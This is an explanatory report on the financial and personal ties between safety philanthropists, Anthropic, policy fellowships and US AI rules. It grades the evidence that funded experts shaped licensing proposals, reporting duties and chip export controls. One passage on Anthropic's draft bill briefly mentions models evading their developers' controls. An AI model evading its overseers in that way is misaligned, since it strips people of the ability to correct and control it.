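| Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic | 2021 | Changed: he and Cari Tuna moved the shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 |
| Seat on Anthropic's board for Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants | By 2023 | Ended in May 2024 |
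| Place on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust for Jason Matheny, head of RAND | 2023 | Ended in December 2023 |
| Karnofsky's relationship with Daniela Amodei, now his wife | By 2017 | Continues |
| Karnofsky's job at Anthropic | January 2025 | Continues |

Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy, according to the company's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. While he was a director, Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest in Anthropic. But he had a director's duty to the company while helping to decide which AI policy groups got grants.

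Matheny joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as a body of five people with no financial stake in the company, who would eventually choose most of its directors. That year, Open Philanthropy gave RAND grants that Matheny could spend at his discretion, and he was recommending to Congress that it license advanced AI. RAND said it had reviewed his position on the trust for conflicts. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* reports that he stepped down after three months to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Since trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, the concern must have been that he held both roles. The Washington Examiner reported that he had also once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

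Only one of the five original trustees of Anthropic's trust remains. But the trust is still linked to a Washington think tank through Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and is now a trustee (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). CNAS has received several Open Philanthropy grants for work on AI, including one in 2020 for Paul Scharre, a researcher who later advocated licensing. CNAS says it takes no institutional positions on policy.

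Stretton's complaint was about 2023, when several of these ties existed at once, and the fact that they later ended doesn't change what he saw. But critics can't use Matheny's three months as a trustee to explain advice that RAND gives today.

### Who has Moskovitz's shares

In 2023 Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. He and Tuna later gave the stake to a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally from selling it, according to a New York Times article that Jacobine reproduces. Their spokesperson, Mike Levine, wouldn't name the nonprofit.

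Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, says that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, holds the couple's Anthropic shares. By his account, the shares were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and they now make up most of the foundation's portfolio. Nobody at the foundation has confirmed this, but private foundations have to report their investments in a public tax return, so others can check his account.

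If Bass is right, the transfer ended the couple's personal financial interest but not their foundation's. Horizon's largest known donor would have more to give away whenever Anthropic's shares rose.

The foundation would have little control over the company, though. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, while the trust elects a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Dario Amodei also votes the shares held by two charities, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). A charity can therefore depend on Anthropic's share price without having any say in what the company does.

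Bass goes much further, saying that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is effectively "on Anthropic's payroll" because its funders depend on Anthropic stock. But a grant from a foundation that owns shares in Anthropic isn't payment from Anthropic. METR also refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and in October 2026 it questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report. Still, a foundation with most of its money in one company has a clear financial interest in that company's success. It could remove most of that conflict of interest by selling the shares.

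### Fellows and other job moves

There is little evidence about the fellows' own ties to AI companies. Senator Blumenthal's fellow in 2023 came straight from OpenAI. Horizon's retention rate suggests that few fellows go directly to AI companies afterwards, unless Horizon counts a job on a company's policy team as a policy role. A list of where each former fellow works would show how many are at AI companies.

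It is also hard to tell whether AI company employees help fund the fellowships. The Washington Examiner reported that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation has passed millions of dollars to Horizon. The foundation manages money for many wealthy people in the technology industry, who can recommend grants anonymously.

More senior people have moved in both directions. Christiano was one of the first members of Anthropic's trust, and left in April 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute, which tests the models of Anthropic and its competitors. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Cuéllar's move is more awkward because a trustee is supposed to be independent of the company's management. It shows that a trustee might reasonably hope for a job at Anthropic, though not that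 Cuéllar went easy on the company while he was a trustee.

Funders expect some of this movement. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Semafor that philanthropy can build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the experts. That could be very useful to an agency that can't find qualified staff. It also means some future regulators may owe their careers to the donor.

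### Four kinds of conflict

A person can have a conflict of interest because of money, loyalty, ambition or belief. Each requires different evidence to establish, though people who object to these ties often treat the ties as one problem.

| Source of conflict | Example | Evidence that it affected someone's work |
|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | A foundation can give away more if Anthropic's shares rise | Records of the holding, and grants or advice that favoured Anthropic against the donor's stated priorities |
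| Loyalty to friends or family | Karnofsky's marriage, and his friendship with Dario Amodei | Gentler treatment of Anthropic than of a rival that had done the same thing |
| Hope of a future job | A fellow who wants to work at an AI company | Dates of job talks, and softer advice from fellows who later joined a company than from those who didn't |
| Shared belief | A fellow and a company founder who both fear catastrophe | Writings from before they had any tie, and support for the same rules even when those rules would hurt the company |

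Levine's reply to Politico in 2023 dealt only with money. He called the idea that the funder or its grantees had "pecuniary interests" as a motive "misguided". That is probably true of most fellows, who own no part of Moskovitz's stake. But Karnofsky could have been completely indifferent to money and still have found it hard to fund an attack on his wife's company. (He also had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, which he disclosed.)

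Shared belief becomes a problem when a donor selects for it without the office knowing. Otherwise it is an odd thing to call a conflict of interest, because everyone who works on policy has beliefs, and no senator would expect a nuclear weapons adviser to have no opinion about nuclear war. On the available evidence, shared belief is also the most likely of the four to have affected what fellows did, since Open Philanthropy asked its first applicants to share its priorities. There is no comparable evidence that it asked anyone to protect Anthropic.

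The four motives are hard to tell apart because they usually lead to the same behavior. An employee of a funded group who praises Anthropic might own its shares, have friends there, want to work there or simply think it is the most careful company. Cases in which the motives conflict are more informative. On the day Anthropic went public in November 2026, for example, Moskovitz said that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". A slower race would presumably make the shares he gave away worth less. Such a statement is easy to make, but a donor who funds AI policy to make Anthropic rich would be unlikely to make it.

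### The coming money from Anthropic's staff

All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the combined pledges at about $37.8 billion. Staff could sell up to $6 billion of shares that February. By late November, after the company's listing, its market value was closer to $1 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). If the founders still owned the same fraction of the company, their pledges would be worth about $100 billion.

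Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares to a fund that will give to charities and perhaps to workers who lose their jobs to AI, Kahn reported. Those shares would be worth about $50 billion at the same valuation. Coefficient Giving, by comparison, expected to give away about $2 billion in 2026.

Much of the new money may go to malaria nets and other causes unrelated to AI policy, and the pledges aren't legally binding. But many people expect Coefficient Giving to advise Anthropic's donors. Berger told Semafor that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he had no idea how much money would come. If 5% of the founders' pledges went to AI policy over ten years, that would average $500 million a year, nearly four times what lobbying firms earned from AI-related work in 2025.

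An AI company's wealth may now pay for the groups that are supposed to watch it, whereas in 2017 a donor gave money to an AI company in the hope of making it safer. Karnofsky, who works on safety policy at Anthropic, has written that its employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this dependence as a danger even if nobody intends it.

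The groups have different policies on money from AI companies and their staff. METR's ban covers executives, and Tarbell doesn't currently accept gifts from staff at the leading AI companies. Epoch AI, a research group, takes money from large AI companies. Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety and two other nonprofits had no published policy on gifts from employees of those companies.

A ban on direct gifts wouldn't stop the same money from arriving through an intermediary such as Coefficient Giving. Pooling donations could make it harder for a donor to punish a particular critic, but donors who work in AI may still prefer groups that don't threaten their industry. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, and accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. The refusal alone doesn't prove this, since a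 funder might also think her campaign is ineffective or wrong.

### Do the rules protect the largest companies?

Ties between donors and companies matter most if the rules the donors' experts favour would make those companies richer. Deborah Raji thinks licensing would do this. She told Politico that only some companies could cope with it, so "it concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Suresh Venkatasubramanian made a similar argument about any rule that limits who may work on "risky" AI.

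Levine said the opposite, writing that rules on the most advanced models would impose "unique hurdles and costs specifically for companies that already have vast resources". He said start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage because they build less dangerous systems and wouldn't have to comply.

Raji and Levine could each be right about a different rule. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. If the rule covers both companies, Raji is right. If it exempts the start-up, Levine is right, at least until the start-up wants to build a model as advanced as its competitors'. Then it has to pay too, and it may still be much poorer than they are.

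Licensing also lets the government refuse permission, which reporting rules don't. An established company may already have its licence, and its experts may have helped write the standard that a newcomer must meet. A duty to report serious incidents adds paperwork but keeps nobody out. The argument that regulation entrenches established companies is therefore much stronger against the licensing plans of 2023 than against most reporting rules.

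The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman urged Congress to adopt it, which critics saw as a way to protect OpenAI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Anthropic had closer ties to Open Philanthropy than OpenAI did by then, yet Clark rejected the policy that Matheny and other funded experts were promoting. He may have thought that licensing would favour OpenAI over Anthropic, but his opposition still counts against the view that these experts were working for Anthropic.

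Positions on bills are better evidence than general remarks, because a bill would impose definite costs on companies. Much of the industry fought SB 1047, which many safety advocates supported, and even Anthropic wanted it to be less prescriptive. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the campaign against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's co-author. He used his own money, so this isn't necessarily OpenAI's position. If these laws had been a reliable way to shut out competitors, the richest companies and their leaders would probably have been keener on them.

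### Anthropic's own draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft is the clearest evidence of what the company wants, or at least would accept. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would test the models and report any such risk within 72 hours, but AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as payment didn't depend on the results.

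*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft uses thresholds of 10^25 computing operations and $500 million in revenue. Small start-ups would be exempt, as Levine predicted for rules of this kind. Even for a company that had just reached the revenue threshold, compliance costs of $10 million would be only 2% of revenue, so the bill doesn't seem to shield Anthropic from competition.

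The company could also benefit because the draft would override some state AI laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and argued that the draft might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are today. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override.

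Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft bill only put the company's published proposals into legislative language for offices that had asked for it, and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but isn't persuaded, saying that people circulate a bill to show what they are asking for. Anthropic agreed to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

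If Congress passed a law like the draft because Anthropic wanted it, and the public was worse off, that would be closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture than to the entrenchment Raji feared. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would all gain from light rules that applied everywhere. In that case the donors' ties to Anthropic would matter only if the people they fund had helped get the law passed. But many safety advocates attacked the draft, and so did Hashim, whose outlet Coefficient Giving funds.

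### The break with the safety movement

The disagreement soon spread from the bill to Anthropic itself. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories included both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster. They accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first.

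The organisers also criticised Anthropic for revising its safety policy in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. Karnofsky led that revision, so a group that Open Philanthropy had funded was attacking the work of Open Philanthropy's co-founder. Any loyalty within this network did not stop the organisers from accusing the company very publicly at a particularly bad time for it.

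Nolan quotes Guidelight's Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Adler had given to a political committee funded mainly by Anthropic, and he evidently saw no contradiction between supporting the same candidates as the company and thinking the company was dangerous.

The split is strong evidence against the idea that safety groups are a front for Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about 2023, when many of the same people regarded the company as an ally and some had formal roles there. It also happened before most of the founders' money had reached any charity. A nonprofit that criticises Anthropic now gives up a possible donation, but one that does so in a few years might lose half its budget.

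## Whether staff and advisers change what governments do

The ties between donors, fellows and AI companies matter much less if the people the donors pay have no effect on policy. Research on congressional staff suggests that some staffers greatly affect what their offices produce, while most have very little effect. But hardly any of this research covers fellows paid by outside funders, and it usually measures how many bills an office produces, not whether a staffer changed what a law says.

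### How much of an office's work depends on its staff

A member of the House can employ up to 18 full-time staff, who write most of the member's bills without putting their names on them. This makes it hard to tell whether a productive office has a good member or good staff. Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, separate the two by following staffers who move between offices. If output falls at the office a staffer leaves and rises at the one she joins, she was probably responsible for some of that output. They use House payroll records from 2016 to 2022, which cover about 15,000 staffers, roughly 2,800 of whom changed offices.

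The main measure was the number of bills that each office originally co-sponsored. Staff explained about 40% of the gap between offices above and below the median, with estimates from 37% to 49% depending on the method. So if one office co-sponsors 20 bills in a quarter and another co-sponsors ten, about four of the ten extra bills are due to differences in staff. By the simplest method, the staff share was lower, at 20% to 25%, for bills that left committee or passed the House, perhaps because committee staff and party leaders matter more at those stages. It was about 40% for bills that became law.

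Individual staffers differ widely from these averages. The median staffer contributes almost no bills, which isn't surprising, since many answer constituents' letters or manage the office. A handful are as productive as members of Congress. Staffers affect output in the quarter they arrive, but Kao and Ji can't distinguish their effect from zero by the quarter they leave. A one-year fellow could therefore be useful quickly, but the finding gives less reason to expect that a fellow will leave an office permanently better at technology policy.

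Staff don't change jobs at random, so a productive person might move to an office that was about to become busier. This is less likely because the data show no sign that output was already changing before people moved. A lobbyist might also follow a staffer from office to office, bringing ideas or even finished bills, and the method would attribute all of that to the staffer. The payroll records would normally omit fellows paid by a nonprofit, so the results apply to them only by analogy.

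The same paper estimates how much members and staff each determine the ideology of their office's bills. Members account for 70% of the differences between offices on the usual left-right scale, but staff account for 78% on a second scale that captures less partisan disagreements. The second result could matter for AI, which doesn't yet divide the parties neatly. But it is a weak basis for claims about AI staff, because political scientists have struggled to say what the second scale measures, and the estimate assumes that people who produce more bills also have more control over the bills' ideology.

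### Experience and staff numbers

Older research links experienced staff to more effective lawmaking. Volden, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*, used data on House members' staff from 1994 to 2008. Members with more experienced legislative staff advanced more bills, and more significant ones, but the benefit went mostly to committee chairs and first-term members. Having a large legislative staff didn't generally help. LegBranch, a website about Congress, reports in its *Memo* that five more years of experience for a member's most experienced legislative staffer is associated with a 17% higher effectiveness score.

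Committees show a similar pattern. *The Institution's Knowledge* (Ommundsen 2023) found that the average experience of a Senate committee's staff predicted how effective the committee was. The number of staff seems to matter more on committees than in members' own offices. According to LegBranch's *How committee staffers clear the runway for legislative action in Congress*, a 50% increase in staff support is associated with a 25% increase in the number of important bills leaving the committee and an 18% increase in hearings.

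Most of these results are correlations, and an ambitious chair might both hire veterans and push harder to pass bills. A sudden loss of staff is a better test because the affected members didn't choose it. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* reports that when House groups that shared legislative staff lost their official resources, their members became less effective on several measures. Leaders of one such group, the Democratic Study Group, had been better than other Democrats at getting bills past committees, but they lost much of that advantage.

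These studies support the general claim that Congress gets more done with good staff. They are weaker evidence for the effect of a typical Horizon fellow, who may arrive with no policy experience and leave within two years.

### What staff believe and whom they hear from

Staff can also affect policy by telling members what voters want. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed senior aides in August 2016. They received answers from 101 people in 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%. The aides guessed what share of their constituents supported each of five policies, and the researchers compared the guesses with estimates from large public surveys.

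The aides guessed voters' views poorly. For example, 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Republican aides were usually further off than Democratic ones, according to Columbia Magazine's *How Congress Misreads Public Opinion*. Aides also tended to assume that voters agreed with them. The average errors of aides who supported a policy and aides who opposed it differed by 17 to 36 percentage points, depending on the policy. A fellow who fears an AI catastrophe, or one who worries about biased algorithms, might therefore overestimate how many voters share that concern without meaning to mislead anyone.

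Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on liberal membership groups made larger errors. This doesn't show that the groups misled them, because whom an aide hears from is partly the office's choice. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, by Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, explains that offices also seek out stakeholders' opinions.

To test influence more directly, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues used a list experiment, which lets people admit something embarrassing indirectly. Half the aides saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a union representative, and said how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus "a group that provided campaign contributions to my Member". The averages were 2.84 and 3.30, which implies that about 45% of aides had changed their thinking after talking to a contributor.

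With so few aides, the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 98%. The contributor may also have had a good argument. More importantly, the study measured aides' perceptions and opinions and didn't examine their effect on policy.

### Evaluations of fellowships

The closest evidence about technology fellows comes from *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, for which Shorr interviewed ten TechCongress fellows and seven of their supervisors in 2018. Seven fellows had worked on letters to agencies or companies, six on hearings and five on meetings in the office. Only two had worked on bills, and one on amendments. If AI fellows do similar work, anyone who looks for their influence only in legislation will miss most of what they do.

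Fellows and supervisors both said that fellows were especially useful in meetings with lobbyists and other visitors, where they could tell when a technical claim was nonsense. This supports the argument that experts help offices resist industry, though the evaluation doesn't trace any policy to such a meeting. One fellow thought technical skill mattered less than people assumed, and credited their success to being "an activist more than a technologist". That remark will carry more weight with readers who already suspect that fellows are covert lobbyists than with those who want more engineers in Congress.

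Shorr worked with the programme's founder and says the project didn't focus on judging performance. It also had no comparison group of offices without fellows. Evaluations of other programmes tend to count the jobs that fellows go on to get. *Supplying State Legislatures With Scientific Expertise*, written by supporters of state fellowships and published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that legislatures or state agencies hired over half the alumni. Like Horizon's retention rate, that figure doesn't show what the alumni changed.

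Researchers have also tested outside advice with a randomised trial, a much stronger design. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a programme that connects researchers with congressional offices. In the pilot, ten offices made 79 requests for evidence on children and young people. In the later trial, the programme affected how much legislators used research evidence in legislation. Offices were randomly assigned to the programme, so their existing interest in research can't easily explain the result.

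A bill can use research without having been changed by it. Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool* summarises a study that interviewed congressional staff and surveyed 68 science fellows, and its title is the study's main conclusion. If that is right, an office may often use its fellow to find better arguments for what it already planned to do.

### Who supplies evidence to AI regulators

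Experts outside government can also send comments to agencies that are considering new rules. These comments are public, so researchers can study them more easily than private advice. Tran and colleagues started with 13,698 comments about AI sent to ten federal agencies. They removed duplicates, comments shorter than two pages and files without usable text, leaving about a fifth to analyse. They used an AI model to extract the citations and checked its accuracy against 101 documents they had labelled by hand.

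The table shows how often each group cited sources for every citation by a business, in comments of the same length.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The figures for businesses may understate how much evidence industry supplies, because companies can leave some of this to their trade associations. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did.

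Commenters of every type often cited their own work. More than half did so at least once, and 38 of the 779 commenters produced 55% of these citations. The 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. An agency that wants to avoid depending on one source should therefore check which organisations its evidence comes from, not just whether it comes from industry. The study doesn't sort commenters by funder, so it can't show how much of the evidence came from groups that safety philanthropy supports.

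Tran and colleagues call civil society groups honest brokers because the groups draw on many kinds of source, but their data don't establish this. A campaign group can cite journal articles, statutes and news stories that all support the same policy, and the study didn't record which policies the comments favoured.

It also couldn't measure whether the evidence changed any rules, since many of the proposals haven't led to regulation. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules on other subjects, in which Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies mention comments partly to protect their rules in court. A think tank named in a final rule may therefore have had no influence on it.

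### How to trace influence over a text

Suppose a fellow joins a senator's office in March, and in September the senator introduces a bill that makes hospitals keep records of automated diagnoses for seven years. As in any particular case, judging whether the fellow caused the seven-year rule requires evidence about that decision.

Dated drafts are the best place to start. If the rule was already in a February draft, the fellow didn't originate it. If it first appears in a draft the fellow wrote in May, the fellow probably wrote the words, although a senior aide may have asked for them. Emails and tracked changes can often show whether one did.

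Outsiders rarely see a bill's drafts, but they can compare the bill with other documents. Shared phrases such as "reasonable measures" are weak evidence that one text borrowed from the other, because drafters constantly copy from existing laws. An unusual definition or a mistake that appears in both texts is much better evidence. The dates still matter, since a think tank might have copied the bill, or both might have copied a lobbyist's draft.

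The people involved can explain things that are missing from the documents, but most have a reason to slant their accounts. Staff at a fellowship programme want to show donors results, while a senator's press officer wants the senator to get the credit. Testimony is more convincing when it is awkward for the person giving it, or when people on opposite sides of the bill give the same account.

The hardest part is working out what would have happened without the fellow. The senator's earlier bills and similar bills from offices without a fellow are useful comparisons. If three of those offices also chose seven years, this fellow probably made little difference. If they all chose two years and the senator had previously supported two, there is a much stronger case that the fellow made a difference.

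Three grades can summarise the evidence for a claim that someone changed a decision.

| Grade | Evidence | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | Dated records or consistent first-hand accounts connect the person to a specific part of the decision, and there is good reason to think it would otherwise have been different | The fellow's draft changes two years to seven, and senior aides confirm that nobody else had proposed it |
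| Plausible | The person worked on the issue, and the timing and content fit, but evidence of their contribution or of the difference it made is missing | The fellow worked on the bill and had earlier published an article calling for seven years |
| Unsupported | The claim rests only on shared funding, shared beliefs or presence in the office, or the dates contradict it | The fellow's donor also funds a group that likes the bill |

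Each grade applies to a claim, not to a person. For example, records might document that the fellow wrote the seven-year rule, while the claim that the senator would otherwise have chosen something else remains only plausible. An unsupported claim might still be true, and better evidence could later raise its grade. Even a documented case isn't necessarily capture, which also requires harm to the public interest.

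### Access, selection and bills that never appear

Access gives staff and advisers an opportunity to change policy, but people often treat it as influence itself. A fellow's attendance at every meeting on a bill, or an adviser's emails sending a plan to 40 congressional staffers, would look the same if everyone ignored the advice. Access can make a claim of influence plausible when the person worked on the issue and the result fits what they wanted, but it can't document that influence.

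Selection is harder to deal with. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues note that members have a strong incentive to hire and keep staff who share their priorities, which complicates any estimate of how staff affect members. McCrain (2020), in *Labor Markets, Policymaking, and Representation in Congress*, likewise argues that staff influence depends on how members choose to use their staffing resources. The problem also applies to fellows, since offices can turn them down. In seven of the ten cases Shorr studied, the office took a fellow because of its committee assignments, so it probably expected to work on technology anyway.

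Suppose offices with AI fellows introduce three AI bills a year on average, while other offices introduce one. The fellows may have added none of the two extra bills if their offices were already introducing three a year before they came.

A better comparison would use offices whose offer a Horizon fellow turned down for another office. These would resemble the offices that got fellows more closely than a random office would, though not perfectly, because fellows may choose the offices most likely to pass legislation.

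Selection doesn't rule out influence, however. An office might have wanted a bill for years without having anyone free to write it. A fellow who completely agrees with the senator can still change what the office does by supplying the time and knowledge.

Influence is easiest to miss when it stops something from happening. One fellow Shorr interviewed phoned other congressional offices that were pursuing technology proposals the fellow thought misguided, and sometimes talked them out of it. Comparing bill texts would not reveal this, or show whether attention to present harms is being crowded out, as ethics researchers fear.

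Abandoned drafts, emails and accounts from former staff can sometimes show that an office was planning a bill and why it stopped. The absence of a bill is not enough to show either, because offices have far more ideas than they can pursue. Claims that company lobbyists stopped a bill, which is often their main goal, should meet the same standard of evidence.

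## Which AI rules can be traced to philanthropy-funded people

Whether people funded by safety philanthropy worked on an AI rule is a separate question from whether they changed it, so each claim needs its own grade of documented, plausible or unsupported.

### Reporting duties for large training runs

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training or planning to train a very large AI model, how they protected it from theft, and how it had done in safety tests. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published in the Federal Register, set the reporting thresholds at 10^26 computing operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, Biden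 told Congress about a second set of duties, which concerned foreign customers who rented American computing power to train large models that might help with cyberattacks. Biden relied on existing emergency and defence-production powers, so he didn't need a vote in Congress, and his successor undid the order without one.

RAND, which had received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy that spring, advised on the order. Days before Biden signed it, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed a "key executive action" due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. Politico later reported that RAND scientist Jeff Alstott and his colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, which contains the reporting duties. RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions,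 which is enough to document that it took part. Senator Ted Cruz cites both news reports in a hostile letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), and adds that the order adopted all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony. But Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed, so he may have told senators what he was already telling the White House. Cruz also gets some things wrong, such as calling Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies.

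It is plausible but not established that the order would have lacked reporting duties without RAND. In July 2023, seven AI companies had already promised the White House that they would test their models before release and share information about risks. Officials clearly wanted such measures and could have turned the promises into duties on their own.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, ending reporting duties that had lasted less than 15 months. Three days later, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for collecting the reports every quarter but never finished it.

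### Licensing and the Senate's plans

Alstott had been promoting a stricter idea since the spring. On April 19, 2023, he emailed a licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The proposal aimed to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Alstott stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said he made the request because the document wasn't final. But by Alstott's account, he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, so he evidently thought it was ready to influence legislation.

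That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models. It would also have required licences for some high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Several funded people could have influenced the framework. Alstott's 40 staffers may have included some of the senators' aides. Matheny had recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in The Washington Post, and Blumenthal had a Horizon fellow working on AI.

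However, Sam Altman of OpenAI had recommended licensing to Blumenthal's subcommittee at a televised hearing in May, so Blumenthal didn't need a confidential memo to come across the idea. It is plausible that RAND contributed, because its staff worked on the issue and the timing fits. The claim that the fellow contributed is unsupported, because the only public information is that the fellow worked on AI in an office that later proposed licensing. Blumenthal's spokesperson said only that the senator "makes his own, independent decisions on policy".

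Congress never passed the framework. In September 2025 the same two senators introduced a narrower bill that would make developers submit their most advanced models to testing by the Energy Department.

Alstott's testimony that September may have affected another senator. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, said that Alstott and other witnesses had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Legislators rarely name a funded adviser as a reason for their concern, but "underscored" suggests that Romney was already frightened. In April 2024 he and three colleagues proposed federal oversight of extreme AI risks, and their later bill expired when that Congress ended.

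Placed staff don't seem to be a reliable way to get strict AI rules. The best test is the offices of the three senators leading on AI for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, which all had Horizon fellows in 2023. Photographs from the Senate's closed AI forum that September show two of these fellows in the room. In May 2024 Schumer and the three senators published a roadmap that called for $32 billion a year in AI research spending outside defence, but it left most questions of regulation to committees and didn't propose licensing.

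The roadmap asked committees to consider long-term risks. A fellow might have suggested that, but so might any of the more than 150 experts who had spoken at the forums. The offices that produced the roadmap had unusually good access to Horizon's fellows, yet AI companies had little reason to fear it.

### Controls on exports of AI chips

The strongest example of a funded expert changing policy from inside government did not come through Horizon or any other fellowship. Matheny, who had founded CSET, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. While there, he hired Benjamin Buchanan, who ran CSET's research on AI and cybersecurity, to help develop AI policy. Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's money at the time.

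The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports, based on records released under the Freedom of Information Act, that Georgetown University, which houses CSET, lent Buchanan to the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month.

This makes him hard to classify. Like Horizon's fellows in federal agencies, he was on loan, but taxpayers paid him, and the official who chose him already knew his work. A donor had helped build the think tank that made him an obvious candidate, and the government then recruited him. He therefore fits better with the advisers than with the placed staff, though someone could reasonably disagree.

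In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the chip restrictions. In his statement to the Examiner, Buchanan didn't dispute this, but stressed that he followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". At the same internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny, by then at RAND, told colleagues that RAND's analyses had informed new controls.

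The evidence for Buchanan's role is strong enough to count it as documented. It is harder to judge whether the controls would have been different without him, because the first Trump administration had already cut off the Chinese technology company Huawei from many American chips and restricted SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Some further tightening was likely under any president. It is plausible, but not documented, that Buchanan made the controls broader or brought them forward.

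The Examiner's article also raises a possible conflict of interest, since Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the controls. But Anthropic had not yet released a product when the controls began, so protecting it from Chinese competitors would have been an unlikely reason for such a large change in American trade policy.

Both Horizon fellows who worked on export controls received offers to stay in government. They may well have contributed something, but Horizon's published profiles don't link either of them to a particular rule.

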